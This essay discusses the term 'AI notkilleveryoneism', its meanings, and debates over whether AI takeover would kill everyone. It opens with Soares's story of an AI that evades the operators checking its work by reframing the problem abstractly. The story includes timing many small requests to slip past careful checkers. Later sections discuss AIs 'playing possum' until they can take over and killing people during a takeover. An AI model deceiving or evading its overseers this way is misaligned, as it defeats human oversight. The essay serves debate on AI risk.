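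Another process in the AI, which deals with stalled work, tries a method that has succeeded on many other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract network, in which some of the points represent operators and some of the numbers represent how carefully those operators check the AI's work. Then it searches the network for a solution, as it would in a strategy game. The best solution is to wait for a particular weekday and to send about a dozen much smaller requests first.

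The AI in the story has found a way to get its instructions past the people who check them. Its training against deception didn't prevent this, because the training covered only thoughts about deceiving people, not thoughts about networks. If the developers extended it to networks, they might make the AI worse at strategy games or at routing internet traffic. The AI then translates the solution back into its original terms, finds that it had all the necessary information from the beginning but couldn't have a certain kind of thought, and starts to investigate why.

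Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, and he expects real systems to reason in stranger ways. More generally, he argues that if deceiving its operators would help an AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and the AI can discover it by many routes. Developers can block the obvious routes without much harm to the AI's abilities. The less obvious ones depend on general skills, such as looking at a problem from another angle, and an AI without those skills wouldn't be very intelligent.

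So developers might easily make a weak system honest but learn little about whether the same method would work on a stronger one. Soares compares this to people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians in a lineup but may still be willing to drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands.

He saw at least two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build an AI that really couldn't further its goals by deceiving them, so that it would always decide not to, however much it thought about it. Or they could make sure the AI never combines its skills in a way that reveals the advantages of deception. He thought most researchers were hoping for the second, and that they would need to understand the AI's thinking far better than they realized.

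The argument is convincing about training that only teaches an AI to avoid certain thoughts, but less convincing about training in general, because the AI in the story treats its own honesty as a fault to work around. Someone more optimistic could reply that training might give an AI a real preference for honesty, which it would apply to new situations as flexibly as everything else it has learned. Soares's first solution allows for this, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely it is to happen by default.

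Nobody dies in the story, so "AI notkilleveryoneism" explains why Soares cares about the problem but doesn't describe it, and within a few sentences he is writing "AI alignment" again. This makes the word awkward as a technical label. A researcher who works on detecting deception needs a name for that work, and "notkilleveryoneism" names only its ultimate purpose. Christiano used a longer phrase for the purpose, "figuring out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill us", and kept short words such as "alignment", "robustness" and "interpretability" for the technical problems.

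### A forum, a blog post and three meanings

A commenter on Krueger's 2023 note about alignment and existential safety wanted to rename the AI Alignment Forum, a technical research website with close links to LessWrong, to an easy-to-say variation on "The Technical Research for AIdontkilleveryoneism Forum". The commenter thought that this had always been the site's intended subject, and that alignment research belonged there only if it was relevant to it.

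This person thought "AI existential safety" wouldn't have worked as the name because people tend to shorten it to "AI safety", which often meant self-driving cars. "Safety" also sounded like "community safety", a term for dealing with problems such as harassment.

Krueger replied that people should just say what kind of technical work they do. He wanted to keep "existential safety" for the problem that unites the community, partly because he didn't think anyone could yet say exactly which technical research would help with it. The forum kept its name. The commenter who wanted to change it was asking for something easier to say than "AIdontkilleveryoneism", which was only a placeholder.

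Worley used the word as the title of a blog post on May 10, 2023. The post is only a few lines long and doesn't use the word again. He thought the Future of Life Institute's letter and Yudkowsky's response to it had made the subject acceptable to discuss. He hoped people might now also be able to say both how hard the problem was and that they weren't yet engaging with the hard parts. If so, he thought, people might have to manage the danger through social coordination for a long time before anyone found a technical solution.

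For Worley, the subject included politics. Soares had treated the word as a synonym for "alignment", which is usually a technical field. Christiano used it more narrowly than either, for the part of AI existential safety that deals with the risk of an AI "deliberately" killing everyone. He probably meant to include an AI that knows its plan will kill everyone and carries it out anyway. Taken strictly, though, "deliberately" might exclude one of Soares's main examples, an AI that freezes the Earth because it wants the sun's energy and doesn't care what happens to people.

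The word had therefore acquired several meanings within a few months, without companies' involvement. But these meanings differed in how to prevent extinction and which causes of it to count. None of the three men used the word for problems like a rude chatbot, which people could by then call an alignment problem.

### Who used it later?

By around spring 2023, the word was familiar enough that a LessWrong user called bhauth wrote a post titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page lists the post with others about the community's vocabulary.

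Steven Byrnes used the word in a section heading in *Response to nostalgebraist*: "The 'notkilleveryoneism' pitch is not about longtermism, and that's fine". (Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.) He put the word in quotation marks because he was defending other people's argument. In the comments, someone who appears to be Byrnes says he doesn't use the term himself, though he sometimes talks about "extinction risk".

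Examples like this make the word look more popular than it was. Byrnes defended the argument behind it and Christiano liked the proposal, but both seem to have preferred other words for their own work. Soares and Worley did use it themselves, though Soares immediately rephrased it and Worley used it only for a title.

The word could also refer to a group of people, a natural use for a word that ends in "-ism". In 2025, an online commenter wrote about "team 'AI Notkilleveryoneism'". By then, "the AI safety community" could include people who thought extinction was a distraction, so someone who wanted to refer only to those worried about extinction needed another term.

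The most prominent user of the word may be AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an X account that posts memes about the dangers of AI. It is the main source for the AI Safety Memes Wiki, a large collection that Victor Li and others compiled. plex, who announced the collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that AISafety.info had adopted it along with other regularly updated resources, such as an index of videos. People disagree about whether memes help or harm the cause, but plex thought that memes could, at their best, make key points memorable and easy to share, and that an index of them might be quite helpful as well as fun.

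The account's handle is @AISafetyMemes, and the wiki also has "AI Safety" in its name. Both presumably kept the older term so that people could find them and know what they were about. AISafety.info has the older term in its name too, and lists "AI notkilleveryoneism" among terms that people use less often.

### Did institutions ever adopt it?

AI companies, legislatures, academic journals and large news organizations don't seem to have adopted the word. MIRI came closest by publishing *Deep Deceptiveness* on its site, but the post was Soares's own work, not a statement of MIRI's position. And since Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the post isn't much evidence that the word had spread.

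Some people who shared the concern used other names in 2026. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, for example, Krueger calls the people worried about extinction "the AI x-safety community".

The style of the joke has lasted better than the word. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a training camp of that name for social media influencers. Its organizers hope that a few seconds of fame might affect public opinion more than fifteen years of posts on LessWrong. Like Yudkowsky's word, the name is a deliberately silly way to refer to human extinction, but it is easy to read aloud and is phrased as a request rather than a doctrine. The blogger Aella said such training was necessary because she had watched "nerds try to communicate" and found that they didn't know how to talk.

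## Why would an ugly name be harder for companies to take over?

Companies benefit from calling their work "AI safety", but they would gain very little from calling the same work "AI notkilleveryoneism". The ugly name also makes clear what success would be, so people can tell when someone is using it for something else. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in one place, but most of its parts appear in disputes about the older names.

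### Why people borrow respectable names

Suppose a small group starts a field and gives it a sober name. After some years, well-known scientists say the field matters, donors put its name on their grants, and journalists know roughly what it studies. People doing related work can then get some of that recognition and funding by using the name, usually without lying. For example, someone who stops chatbots from insulting customers is making AI safer in an ordinary sense of the word.

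Landau-Taylor thinks people took the name on purpose. He argues in *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* that those worried about extinction had better arguments and more eminent supporters than anyone else who wanted to restrain AI. Campaigners against misinformation and algorithmic bias therefore kept trying to gain their authority by taking their name, and the people worried about extinction moved to a new one rather than fight over it in public.

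Landau-Taylor is hostile to all these groups, and he makes the borrowing sound more calculated than it probably was. In a LessWrong discussion of the same blurring, one person put much of the blame on the people trying to prevent extinction. This person said that safety staff at OpenAI had treated protecting the company's brand and preventing extinction as one subject because it gave them more influence inside the company.

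Somebody else had a more innocent explanation. A researcher decides that alignment is important and looks for an experiment to run. Nobody can run one on human extinction, so the researcher tests something similar on a small model, then brings up the long-term danger when explaining why the result matters. Psychologists do much the same when they want to understand the mind but study twenty undergraduates because that is what they can afford. Other academics know how to discount such claims. But AI researchers also make many of the decisions at AI companies, so the habit spread there, and nobody found it odd that a "long-term safety" team worked mostly on toy problems.

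If a hundred people use a word to mean preventing extinction and ten thousand use it to mean making products behave properly, a newcomer will hear the product meaning about 99% of the time and reasonably conclude that this is what the word means. The original hundred will then seem to be misusing it.

An ugly name is supposed to prevent this from the start. A marketing department would gain no prestige by using "notkilleveryoneism". The name would also make innocent drift in its meaning easier to notice. A researcher who had trained a small model not to flatter people would have to call this a contribution to notkilleveryoneism, and would probably see that the claim needed more argument.

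Explicitness and ugliness are separate qualities in a name. "Preventing human extinction by AI" makes clear what would count as success, but it is dignified. An ugly word made from Greek roots would put off marketing departments without telling anybody what it meant. Explicitness is probably more important, since it still helps after someone has decided to borrow the name. But ugliness also helps because people can't quietly shorten an ugly name to something respectable, as they do when they cut "AI existential safety" down to "AI safety".

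### One announcement in three wordings

If a company's new chatbot insults users half as often as the old one did, the company can truthfully announce, "Our new model is safer." It could say the same if the model leaked less private data or refused more requests for help with making poison. The statement might even be true if one of these had improved while another had become worse. By saying "safer," the company commits itself only to reducing some harm, and it gets to choose which.

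If the announcement were instead "Our new model is more aligned," it would rule out a little more, since a model that did less harm only because it was stupider wouldn't qualify. The company would be claiming that the model behaves more as somebody intended, without saying who. If a chatbot refuses a user's request to swear because the company trained it not to, it is aligned with the company, even though the user wanted something else.

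The word "more" is also convenient for companies. Krueger points out in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that no AI has ever been perfectly aligned, and nobody knows how aligned is aligned enough. He adds that current methods may stop working on much smarter systems, which might only pretend to behave well. AI companies also plan to have AIs build smarter AIs, which could work completely differently from today's models. A company can truthfully call this year's model "more aligned" without having any idea what to do about these problems.

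The last example is "Our new model is better at notkilleveryoneism." Readers would naturally ask how bad the old one was, because the claim implies that it had some chance of killing everyone and that the company sold it anyway. To support the claim, the company would need an estimate of that chance and a reason to think it was lower for the new model. It might show that the new model lacks some ability that killing everyone would require, or that it wouldn't kill everyone even if it could. The figures on insults show neither, as a reader with no technical knowledge can see.

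It is hard to imagine a legal department approving that sentence. This probably protects the word more than its sound does.

The company would still have some leeway, because it would be talking about a probability. Soares's 2022 post adopted Yudkowsky's standard of at most a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. In a comment on the post, David Johnston asked whether the fifty percent was Soares's own estimate or that of an imaginary person who knew as much about the AI as anyone practically could. He also asked whether, given two such AIs in parallel universes with minor random differences, there was only a twenty-five percent chance that both would kill more than a billion people.

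If the outcome in each universe is a matter of luck, like a coin toss, then the answer is yes, because the chance of two disasters is half of a half, or a quarter. But suppose the AI either has murderous goals or doesn't, and its developers can't tell which. Both copies would then have the same goals, so the chance of two disasters would still be fifty percent. A company could then lower its estimate without changing the AI, by examining it more closely and becoming more confident that it is safe. That can be legitimate, because good evidence ought to change an estimate. But "better at notkilleveryoneism" might then mean either that the model had become less dangerous or only that the company had become more confident in it.

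### Would everyone agree on what it means?

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter divided people into "AI-don't-say-mean-things-ists" and "AI-don't-kill-everyone-ists". The commenter wondered whether the people worried about killing should pick a less ambiguous name, since the people worried about mean remarks were unlikely to give up "alignment" or "safety". One argument was that "don't kill everyone" has a stable meaning, since practically every human in recorded history would agree on whether an AI had obeyed it. Ideas about what counts as a mean remark change quickly, and even the people who care most about them disagree.

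We can expect some drift in a name's meaning even if companies are completely honest. A company that trains its models not to offend people has to keep revising its idea of what is offensive, and the meaning of any name for that work will change too. "AI notkilleveryoneism" avoids this source of drift because the idea of everyone being dead doesn't need revising.

The commenter also worried about politics. If one political side owned the name, half of the money and influence would be out of reach. The friendly half might also do less for people who had nowhere else to go. Voters who found the rules about mean remarks overbearing would assume that extinction was a new excuse for a policy they had already rejected.

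Krueger makes fun of a similar confusion in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. He imagines future historians wondering why AI ethics people hated the safety people for being the same as the accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible, while the accelerationists hated the safety people for being the same as the ethicists. A name that nobody could apply to chatbot politeness might at least have stopped accelerationists from confusing the safety people with the ethicists.

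Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought both groups faced the same problem, that engineers couldn't control what they had built. If engineers can't stop a chatbot from swearing when a user tries to make it swear, they presumably can't stop it from blowing up the planet when someone's instructions imply that it should. So a company whose chatbot keeps misbehaving has good reason to worry about notkilleveryoneism. But a company with a polite chatbot hasn't learned much about that risk, because it is easier to control the language of a system that couldn't blow up the planet anyway.

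The stable meaning is also less useful than it looks, because nobody would be alive to confirm that an AI had killed everyone. People can argue only about how likely that is, and they disagree enormously.

### Passing with a weak model

Every AI system so far meets the literal standard of "notkilleveryoneism", since none has killed everyone. Replying to a comment under So8res's post, Rob Bensinger remarked that people already knew how to build AI systems that don't destroy the world, meaning that this wasn't enough. The word leaves out Yudkowsky's condition that the AI also be powerful enough to matter.

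People easily leave out the condition. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that what we really want is an AI that won't kill us all. It also counts ChatGPT as an AGI, though not a human-level one. Together, these claims mean OpenAI had already given us what we really want.

OpenAI probably wouldn't have cared to announce that it hadn't killed everyone. The claim is easy to make, but a company that boasted about it would attract jokes rather than grants, and wouldn't gain the goodwill that makes a name worth adopting.

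This defense gets weaker as AI becomes more powerful. Once customers and governments seriously believe that a model could kill everyone, a company benefits from saying that its own model won't, and it can point to a perfect record. But a misaligned AI could have the same record, because it might "play possum", as someone put it in a LessWrong thread, and avoid causing smaller catastrophes until it could take over for good. The word makes the company's promise clear but doesn't help anyone check whether the promise is true.

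### Who else would it put off?

A name too embarrassing for a marketing department to print will probably be too embarrassing for a civil servant to put in a briefing, and an academic journal won't want it in a title. Companies may well suffer least from this, because they can keep calling their work "AI safety" and keep whatever goodwill that name still brings. A new research group with a ridiculous name loses that goodwill and gains only clarity. Even if the new name worked perfectly, it wouldn't recover the old ones.

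An ugly name might also leave outsiders to choose a different one. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political program, so outsiders needed a name for it and would choose their own until its supporters agreed on one. By early 2025, according to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, the only widely understood name for these supporters was "AI Doomers", which their opponents had invented.

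A little evidence on how much bluntness hurts a proposal's chances comes from SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares writes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that he advised making the bill much more explicit about the threat of extinction and the need for regulation strong enough to prevent it. The first drafts had very little force, and the legislature removed most of that before passing the bill. The governor then vetoed it.

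A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill thought this showed that Soares's advice was completely wrong, because even the mild version had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares disagreed. He had noticed statements like Senator Ted Cruz's that regulation would put the United States behind China in the race to lead in AI. Someone who says this apparently sees AI as a prize, and a bill about annual reports was unlikely to change his mind.

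Nobody knows how a blunter bill would have done, so one veto can't settle the argument. But Soares was recommending that people talk about extinction, which a senator can do in a speech without embarrassment. If he is right, SB 1047 is a point in favor of plain language, but not of the word "notkilleveryoneism", which no legislature would put in a statute.

### Pragmaticism

The word may also have kept its meaning only because hardly anyone used it. A commenter on Krueger's 2023 note argued that no mainstream word can reliably refer to catastrophic risk until the *idea* of catastrophic risk is mainstream. Before then, either people will water the word down for a while or it will stay obscure. Another commenter thought that even "catastrophic risk" could come to mean accidents that killed dozens of people rather than millions. "Existential risk" seemed safer to this commenter, though its meaning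 might shift too.

"Superintelligence" fits this theory well, since it kept its meaning only until President Trump took it up. But a defender of ugly names could say he wanted the word precisely because it sounds splendid. No government would use "notkilleveryoneism" in the name of a challenge for schoolchildren.

To test whether ugliness helps, we would need an ugly word that became popular, and those are scarce. The best-known attempt to make one is in *What Pragmatism Is* (1905), by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He had invented the word "pragmatism" for the theory that a concept's meaning lies entirely in its conceivable bearing on how people live. The psychologist William James adopted the word for a somewhat different view, and Peirce was fairly gracious about it. Then literary journals began to abuse it, and British critics even called it a poor word for ideas that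 Peirce had designed it to exclude. He decided to "kiss his child good-by" and let "pragmatism" keep its wider meaning. For his original definition he announced a new word, "pragmaticism", which he called "ugly enough to be safe from kidnappers".

He was joking, but he also saw value in ugly words. The philosopher Susan Haack, in an article on this preference, relates it to his distaste for "studying in a literary spirit". Peirce wanted technical terms to have no "sweetness or charms" that might tempt loose writers, and he admired the terminology of chemistry and botany. He didn't expect ugliness to be enough, and also wanted philosophers to feel morally obliged to use a word only as its inventor defined it. It would be hard to impose that obligation on a company's marketing department. The kidnappers he had in mind were careless writers who liked the sound of a word, whereas a company that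 wants a field's goodwill might put up with an ugly name if enough money came with it.

Nobody took over the word "pragmaticism". Philosophers use it mainly for Peirce's own version of pragmatism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats Peirce and James together as pragmatists, and Peirce never completely gave up the word "pragmatism".

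## Is "kill everyone" an accurate description of the risk?

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is made of ordinary English words, so people can compare it with what they expect an AI to do, whereas Peirce could define "pragmaticism" however he liked. Some researchers who worry a great deal about AI takeover think "notkilleveryoneism" is misleading. They believe an AI that seized control of the world might well kill a billion people but would probably leave others alive.

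The fullest argument about this took place in the comments on Steven Byrnes's *Response to nostalgebraist*, the post that defended the word as an appeal to people's ordinary wish not to be murdered. The objector was almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A very similar comment appears under a MIRI strategy document, where people address its writer as "Ryan", and Greenblatt later published a longer estimate based on the same reasoning.

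### Greenblatt and Byrnes

Greenblatt called the arguments that misaligned AIs would kill literally all humans after a takeover "quite weak" and put the chance below 50%, but he also saw a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die. He objected that people were giving up some accuracy by saying "kill literally everyone" because it was convenient. He felt that Yudkowsky and Soares had been somewhat disingenuous, because they often talked about everyone dying but would admit, when pressed, that an AI might plausibly not kill everyone.

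Greenblatt thought that whether an AI takeover would kill everyone could matter more to some listeners than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who care most about the long-term future and would consider it lost even if some humans survived. Someone who mainly wants to stay alive might feel differently about a takeover that most people survived. According to Byrnes, "notkilleveryoneism" is meant to persuade that kind of person.

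Byrnes replied by separating the name of a problem from its probability. He thought Greenblatt was fine with "notkilleveryoneism is the problem we're working on" and was willing to discuss the claim that the chance of an AI takeover was far above 90%, though both of them thought that figure too high. The mistake would be to combine the two and say that the notkilleveryoneism problem had a 90% chance of happening, when the number was an estimate for takeover.

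This distinction is sensible, and many names depend on it. For example, people can work on preventing nuclear war without believing that it is more likely than not.

Greenblatt only partly accepted it. He had no quarrel with people who had considered the counterarguments and still expected everyone to die. But he thought the word was misleading by default if the speaker didn't regard total extinction as a central outcome of a takeover. He compared this to someone claiming to work on "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". A reasonable listener would ask whether this person really expected Putin to kill everyone in the United States, and the person would have to say no. It might be possible if Putin took over the world, but the person mostly wanted to stop him from gaining power because that could lead to a terrible war, with perhaps more than ten million dead, and to bad people ruling for a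 long time. Greenblatt added that he was comparing only the failures of communication, and that the dangers weren't alike.

The comparison is funny because almost nobody thinks Putin will kill every American. It works less well for an outcome with a substantial probability. Greenblatt later estimated that an AI takeover would have about a one in four chance of causing human extinction. The whole danger could reasonably be named after an outcome that likely, even if another outcome is more likely.

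Byrnes accepted much of the criticism. He edited a sentence about doomers being unhappy about AI killing all humans to refer to the "possibility" of this, and linked to Greenblatt's comment beside his remark that he didn't think anyone was being disingenuous. He then searched his old posts for exaggerations and found that his uses of "extinction" were nearly always in vague claims, such as that there was a serious risk of it. Greenblatt apologized for picking on him.

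### How much would it cost to spare people?

Soares makes the main argument on the other side in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is that an indifferent AI would use up what people need to live. He also answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. We keep cows, he says, because we don't yet know how to turn their parts into something more useful to us. The horse population fell dramatically once people had cars, and horses remain because some humans like them. An AI that could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner would have no reason to trade with the person.

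Greenblatt gave two reasons to doubt that an AI would act with complete indifference to people. It might be at least slightly kind, or it might have something to gain from sparing them.

Paul Christiano had already made the case for slight kindness in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually get. Keeping the Earth livable would set the AI back mainly by delaying its expansion into space, probably by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humans spend far more on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano concluded that even a tiny preference about humans, for or against, would matter more than the value of their atoms.

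An AI might also spare people because it expects to gain from doing so. It might one day meet aliens who would pay for living humans. Or it might engage in "acausal trade", in which two parties cooperate without ever communicating, because each can work out what the other would do. In Christiano's example, a civilization simulates AIs that wrongly believe they have just won a war against their makers, and gives resources to the ones that behave kindly. An AI that has taken over the real world can't be certain that it isn't in such a simulation. Sparing people would take almost none of its resources, so even a small chance of the reward might be reason enough to do it.

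Soares said that one idea of this kind had looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it closely. Even if the trades make sense, they may not help living people much. In the discussion of Greenblatt's later estimate, someone pointed out that buyers would want different things, and that some might prefer a perfect copy of humanity in storage to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. The AI might therefore do better by freezing everyone.

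Another person in that discussion thought slight kindness might achieve nothing. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of your fruit money on apples. An AI that slightly likes humans could make the same choice about every galaxy, including ours. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which you would give up a billionth of what you own however rich you became. He thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critic answered that this describes humans well but is a poor guide to systems trained by reinforcement learning.

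Neither Christiano nor Soares could point to an example of a superintelligence. Christiano's figures make it hard to believe that an AI with any real wish not to kill everyone would do so merely to save resources. But they don't show whether an AI would have that wish, and Soares thinks making an AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

An AI could also have a practical reason to kill people while it was still taking over. Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was a war between AIs, in which a lead of a few days might decide the winner even though it hardly mattered to AIs as a whole. A weaker AI might kill people because it had no other way to make sure they weren't a threat. One of Greenblatt's critics argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage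 and rival AIs, and that releasing a deadly virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

Greenblatt answered that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. Several others pointed out a difference, which is that coup leaders want people to rule over. His better point was that mass killing might provoke a stronger response from the survivors, whereas the AI could gain power gradually until nobody could resist.

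### A rough estimate

Greenblatt quantified these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He warned that the notes were low-effort and the topic very speculative.

He began with the danger that AIs would kill people as a by-product of rapid industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. He thought it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, but he saw a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, or might never get around to it, as human organizations rarely do a good job of their smallest priorities. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and works. The AIs might also care much more than this, or might not want rapid growth. After allowing for both possibilities, he put the chance that industrial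 growth would kill everyone at 15%.

He added about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead, perhaps because humans featured heavily in their training, and about 5% for killing during the takeover. This brought the total chance of extinction to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half.

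Every input is a guess, so the result is unstable. An earlier comment under Soares's post, probably also by Greenblatt, had implied a one in three chance of extinction after a takeover, but the commenter later lowered the chance of even 99% of people dying to about 20%. Another person who worked through the question expected about 89% of people to die.

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about how many people an AI takeover would kill should change what most people do. Preventing a takeover is the obvious response whether it would kill a quarter of humanity or nine tenths. The accuracy of "kill everyone" therefore matters less for deciding what to work on than for deciding what one can honestly tell the public.

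### Does it count if the AI sells you to aliens?

Yudkowsky and Soares had both mentioned that people might survive in some form. Greenblatt quoted Yudkowsky as saying that he sometimes brought up "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later". He thought this covered most of the relevant hopes and fears without raising strange questions that he didn't expect people to reason about well. Soares was somewhat persuaded that it could be misleading to leave out the possibility that an AI might store people's brain states, and that somebody might later run them in an altered form or put them in an alien zoo.

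Greenblatt thought they should go further, because keeping people physically alive wouldn't take an AI many more resources than storing their brains. Anyone who considers storage plausible should therefore consider ordinary survival plausible too.

A commenter on Soares's post had made a harsher complaint, arguing that most people care more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. If the claim that we would almost certainly die were false, making it would frighten people into supporting something Soares wanted for other reasons. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill 100% of humans.

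Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. All the futures he could foresee involved something he would squarely call death, with the bodies of you and everyone you love consumed. He noted that most people believe in some kind of afterlife but still warn their friends of lethal dangers without mentioning it. This is a good answer for futures in which people survive only as brain scans, but it doesn't address those in which they go on living in their own bodies. Soares considered the latter unlikely and admitted he hadn't thought much about the details.

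The argument resumed when MIRI published its communications strategy in May 2024. MIRI wanted policymakers to understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems would "kill everyone, including their children". It said it would tell the truth as it saw it, and had rejected advice to preserve its credibility by not seeming weird. Greenblatt suggested that MIRI either defend the claim properly or say instead that such systems would kill a high fraction of humanity.

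Greenblatt later suggested another wording, "AIs might violently takeover the world". MIRI's communications manager thought this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which humans band together and defeat the robots, whereas she wanted to convey a total loss of control. She also didn't want to spend "weirdness points" on talking about aliens buying brain scans, which she didn't expect to reassure audiences anyway. A critic replied that MIRI had promised not to worry about weirdness points.

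One defender of MIRI's wording said they wouldn't use language as confident as "AI is going to kill everyone" if they thought there was even a 10% chance that humans would survive on a small scale, such as on an asteroid, in an alien zoo or around a single star. They thought the real chance was far lower. If they came to expect survivors, they would want MIRI to change its message, even if that made it less forceful.

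By that standard, "kill everyone" is an honest statement of what some people at MIRI believe. It is less suitable as the name of a field, because not everyone in the field believes it. Greenblatt, for example, works full-time on reducing the risk from AI but expects survivors in most takeovers.

### Takeover, mass death and extinction

One reader of the discussion under Soares's post had assumed that nearly everyone there expected unaligned AI to cause human extinction. When the reader learned that they didn't, he or she no longer knew whether "P(doom)", a common shorthand for the probability of disaster from AI, meant the chance of unaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general.

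An example with invented numbers shows that the risk of an AI takeover can be much higher than the risk of human extinction. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, AI systems take over the world in 300. More than a billion people die in 150 of those 300, and everyone dies in 60 of those 150.

| Outcome (invented numbers) | Futures out of 1,000 | Overall chance | Chance given a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
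| AI takeover | 300 | 30% | 100% |
| Takeover that kills more than a billion people | 150 | 15% | 50% |
| Takeover that kills everyone | 60 | 6% | 20% |

Three people who agreed with every number in the table could report a P(doom) of 30%, 15% or 6%. If the first said AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone, that figure would be five times too high.

The choice of outcome can also change which project looks best. Suppose one group of researchers makes AIs slightly kinder, so that a few people survive in half of the 60 extinction futures. The chance of extinction falls from 6% to 3%, but the chance of a takeover is still 30%, and a billion people still die in 15% of futures. Another group gets governments to adopt rules that prevent a third of all takeovers, including a third of the deadly ones. The chance of a takeover falls to 20%, mass death to 10% and extinction to 4%.

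Someone who takes "notkilleveryoneism" literally would have to prefer the first project, because a 3% chance of extinction is lower than a 4% chance. Almost nobody who uses the word would agree, because the second project prevents a hundred takeovers, and in fifty of those, more than a billion people would have died.

The two risks are nearly equal for someone who expects almost every takeover to end in extinction. If everyone died in 297 of the 300 takeovers, the chance of takeover would be 30% and the chance of extinction 29.7%, and one could use either number without misleading anybody. This is roughly what Soares and Yudkowsky expect, which may explain why the word seemed accurate enough to them.

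### What the word leaves out

Survivors of an AI takeover might live on Earth under AI surveillance, or even get a solar system or two and have decent lives, but they would never again decide what happened to the rest of the universe. People who replied to Greenblatt disagreed about how bad this would be. One thought most reasonable people would treat the survival of a few brain scans as equivalent to everyone dying. Another expected the average person to be much more alarmed by extinction than by a takeover that left daily life mostly intact, and thought the reasons for this weren't necessarily bad. A third called even keeping the solar system an "utter loss", because humanity would have given up nearly all the space where life and happiness could have existed.

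Any future with survivors meets the literal goal of "notkilleveryoneism", even one in which the survivors would rather be dead. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might do terrible things to people as a threat against somebody who cared about them. An AI might also rewire everyone's brain to approve of it. He counts the second case as death because the people who existed before would in effect be gone, but a literal-minded reader would probably say that the AI had killed no one. A future like this could be worse than extinction, which would make "notkilleveryoneism" the wrong goal.

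The name also leaves out the good futures that humanity might never reach. Soares made the same complaint about "safety" in 2022. A commenter on his post thought "existential safety" had a similar problem, because people already mistake "existential risk" for extinction risk, and adding "safety" makes it sound as if the only goal is to prevent bad things. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would completely satisfy "notkilleveryoneism". MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development, but says in a footnote to its strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic.

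The word also covers every human extinction regardless of what follows, though people disagree about what that might be. Byrnes and nostalgebraist both think a future without humans could conceivably be good if it were full of love, beauty and adventure. Byrnes thinks it would be bad if the AIs had nothing like friendship or compassion, however well they cooperated. He points out that companies often cooperate without caring about each other's profits, so a civilization of AIs could run smoothly even if none of them cared about anyone.

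Worley found it weird to discuss stakes beyond human extinction. He was describing a limit on what people could comfortably say, and "notkilleveryoneism" stays within that limit. Byrnes doesn't mind this, and the MIRI defender who would have dropped "kill everyone" at 10% took a similar view. The defender thought it mattered more, philosophically, that humanity might lose almost all the value of the long-term future, and felt obliged to say so in public fairly regularly. But they didn't always include it in their sixty-second explanation of AI risk, and they found the thought of their family and friends all dying soon upsetting enough.

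## Did the joke make the concern seem unserious?

The word "notkilleveryoneism" is an internet joke and sounds like one, which puts off people who think it is accurate. On LessWrong, bhauth wrote that it "sounds dumb". Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone may still not want to say it to a senator.

A witness who used the word at a hearing would have to repeat it for the stenographer and then explain it, while the committee thought about her vocabulary instead of the danger. Her listeners would also learn that she belongs to a group with its own jokes, and they might wonder what else the group believes. The joke might even reassure them, because they could think she wouldn't have a funny name for it if she really expected her children to die.

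The more detailed arguments tend to be about similar words. *Language and my frustration continue in our RSI*, a LessWrong post, tells people to stop saying "FOOM", which imitates the sound of an explosion and means a very sudden jump in an AI's abilities. The writer finds the word fun but doubts that many people like silly terms in serious discussions. The post recommends the duller "sudden capabilities increase", though it addresses its own readers as "AI-not-kill-everyone-ists". The writer argues that campaigners have a limited number of "weirdness points", meaning they can say only so many strange things before people stop listening, and that they will need most of those points to tell the world to stop building AGI.

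Another LessWrong commenter warned campaigners against moral attacks on ordinary researchers at AI companies. The commenter, who called the cause "AI Notkilleveryoneism", wrote that its main obstacle was a lack of credibility, because people think "this sounds like science fiction".

Both writers were talking to people who already knew the joke, and perhaps it does no harm among friends, but anybody can read LessWrong, including journalists and senators' staff. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Steven Byrnes says that calling himself a "doomer" "sounds cool," though he concedes that it may be bad PR.

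### Silly names that people took seriously

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to "FOOM" as a "cute pet name". It argued that cute names stop people from taking an idea seriously, and offered "woke" as an example that "basically speaks for itself".

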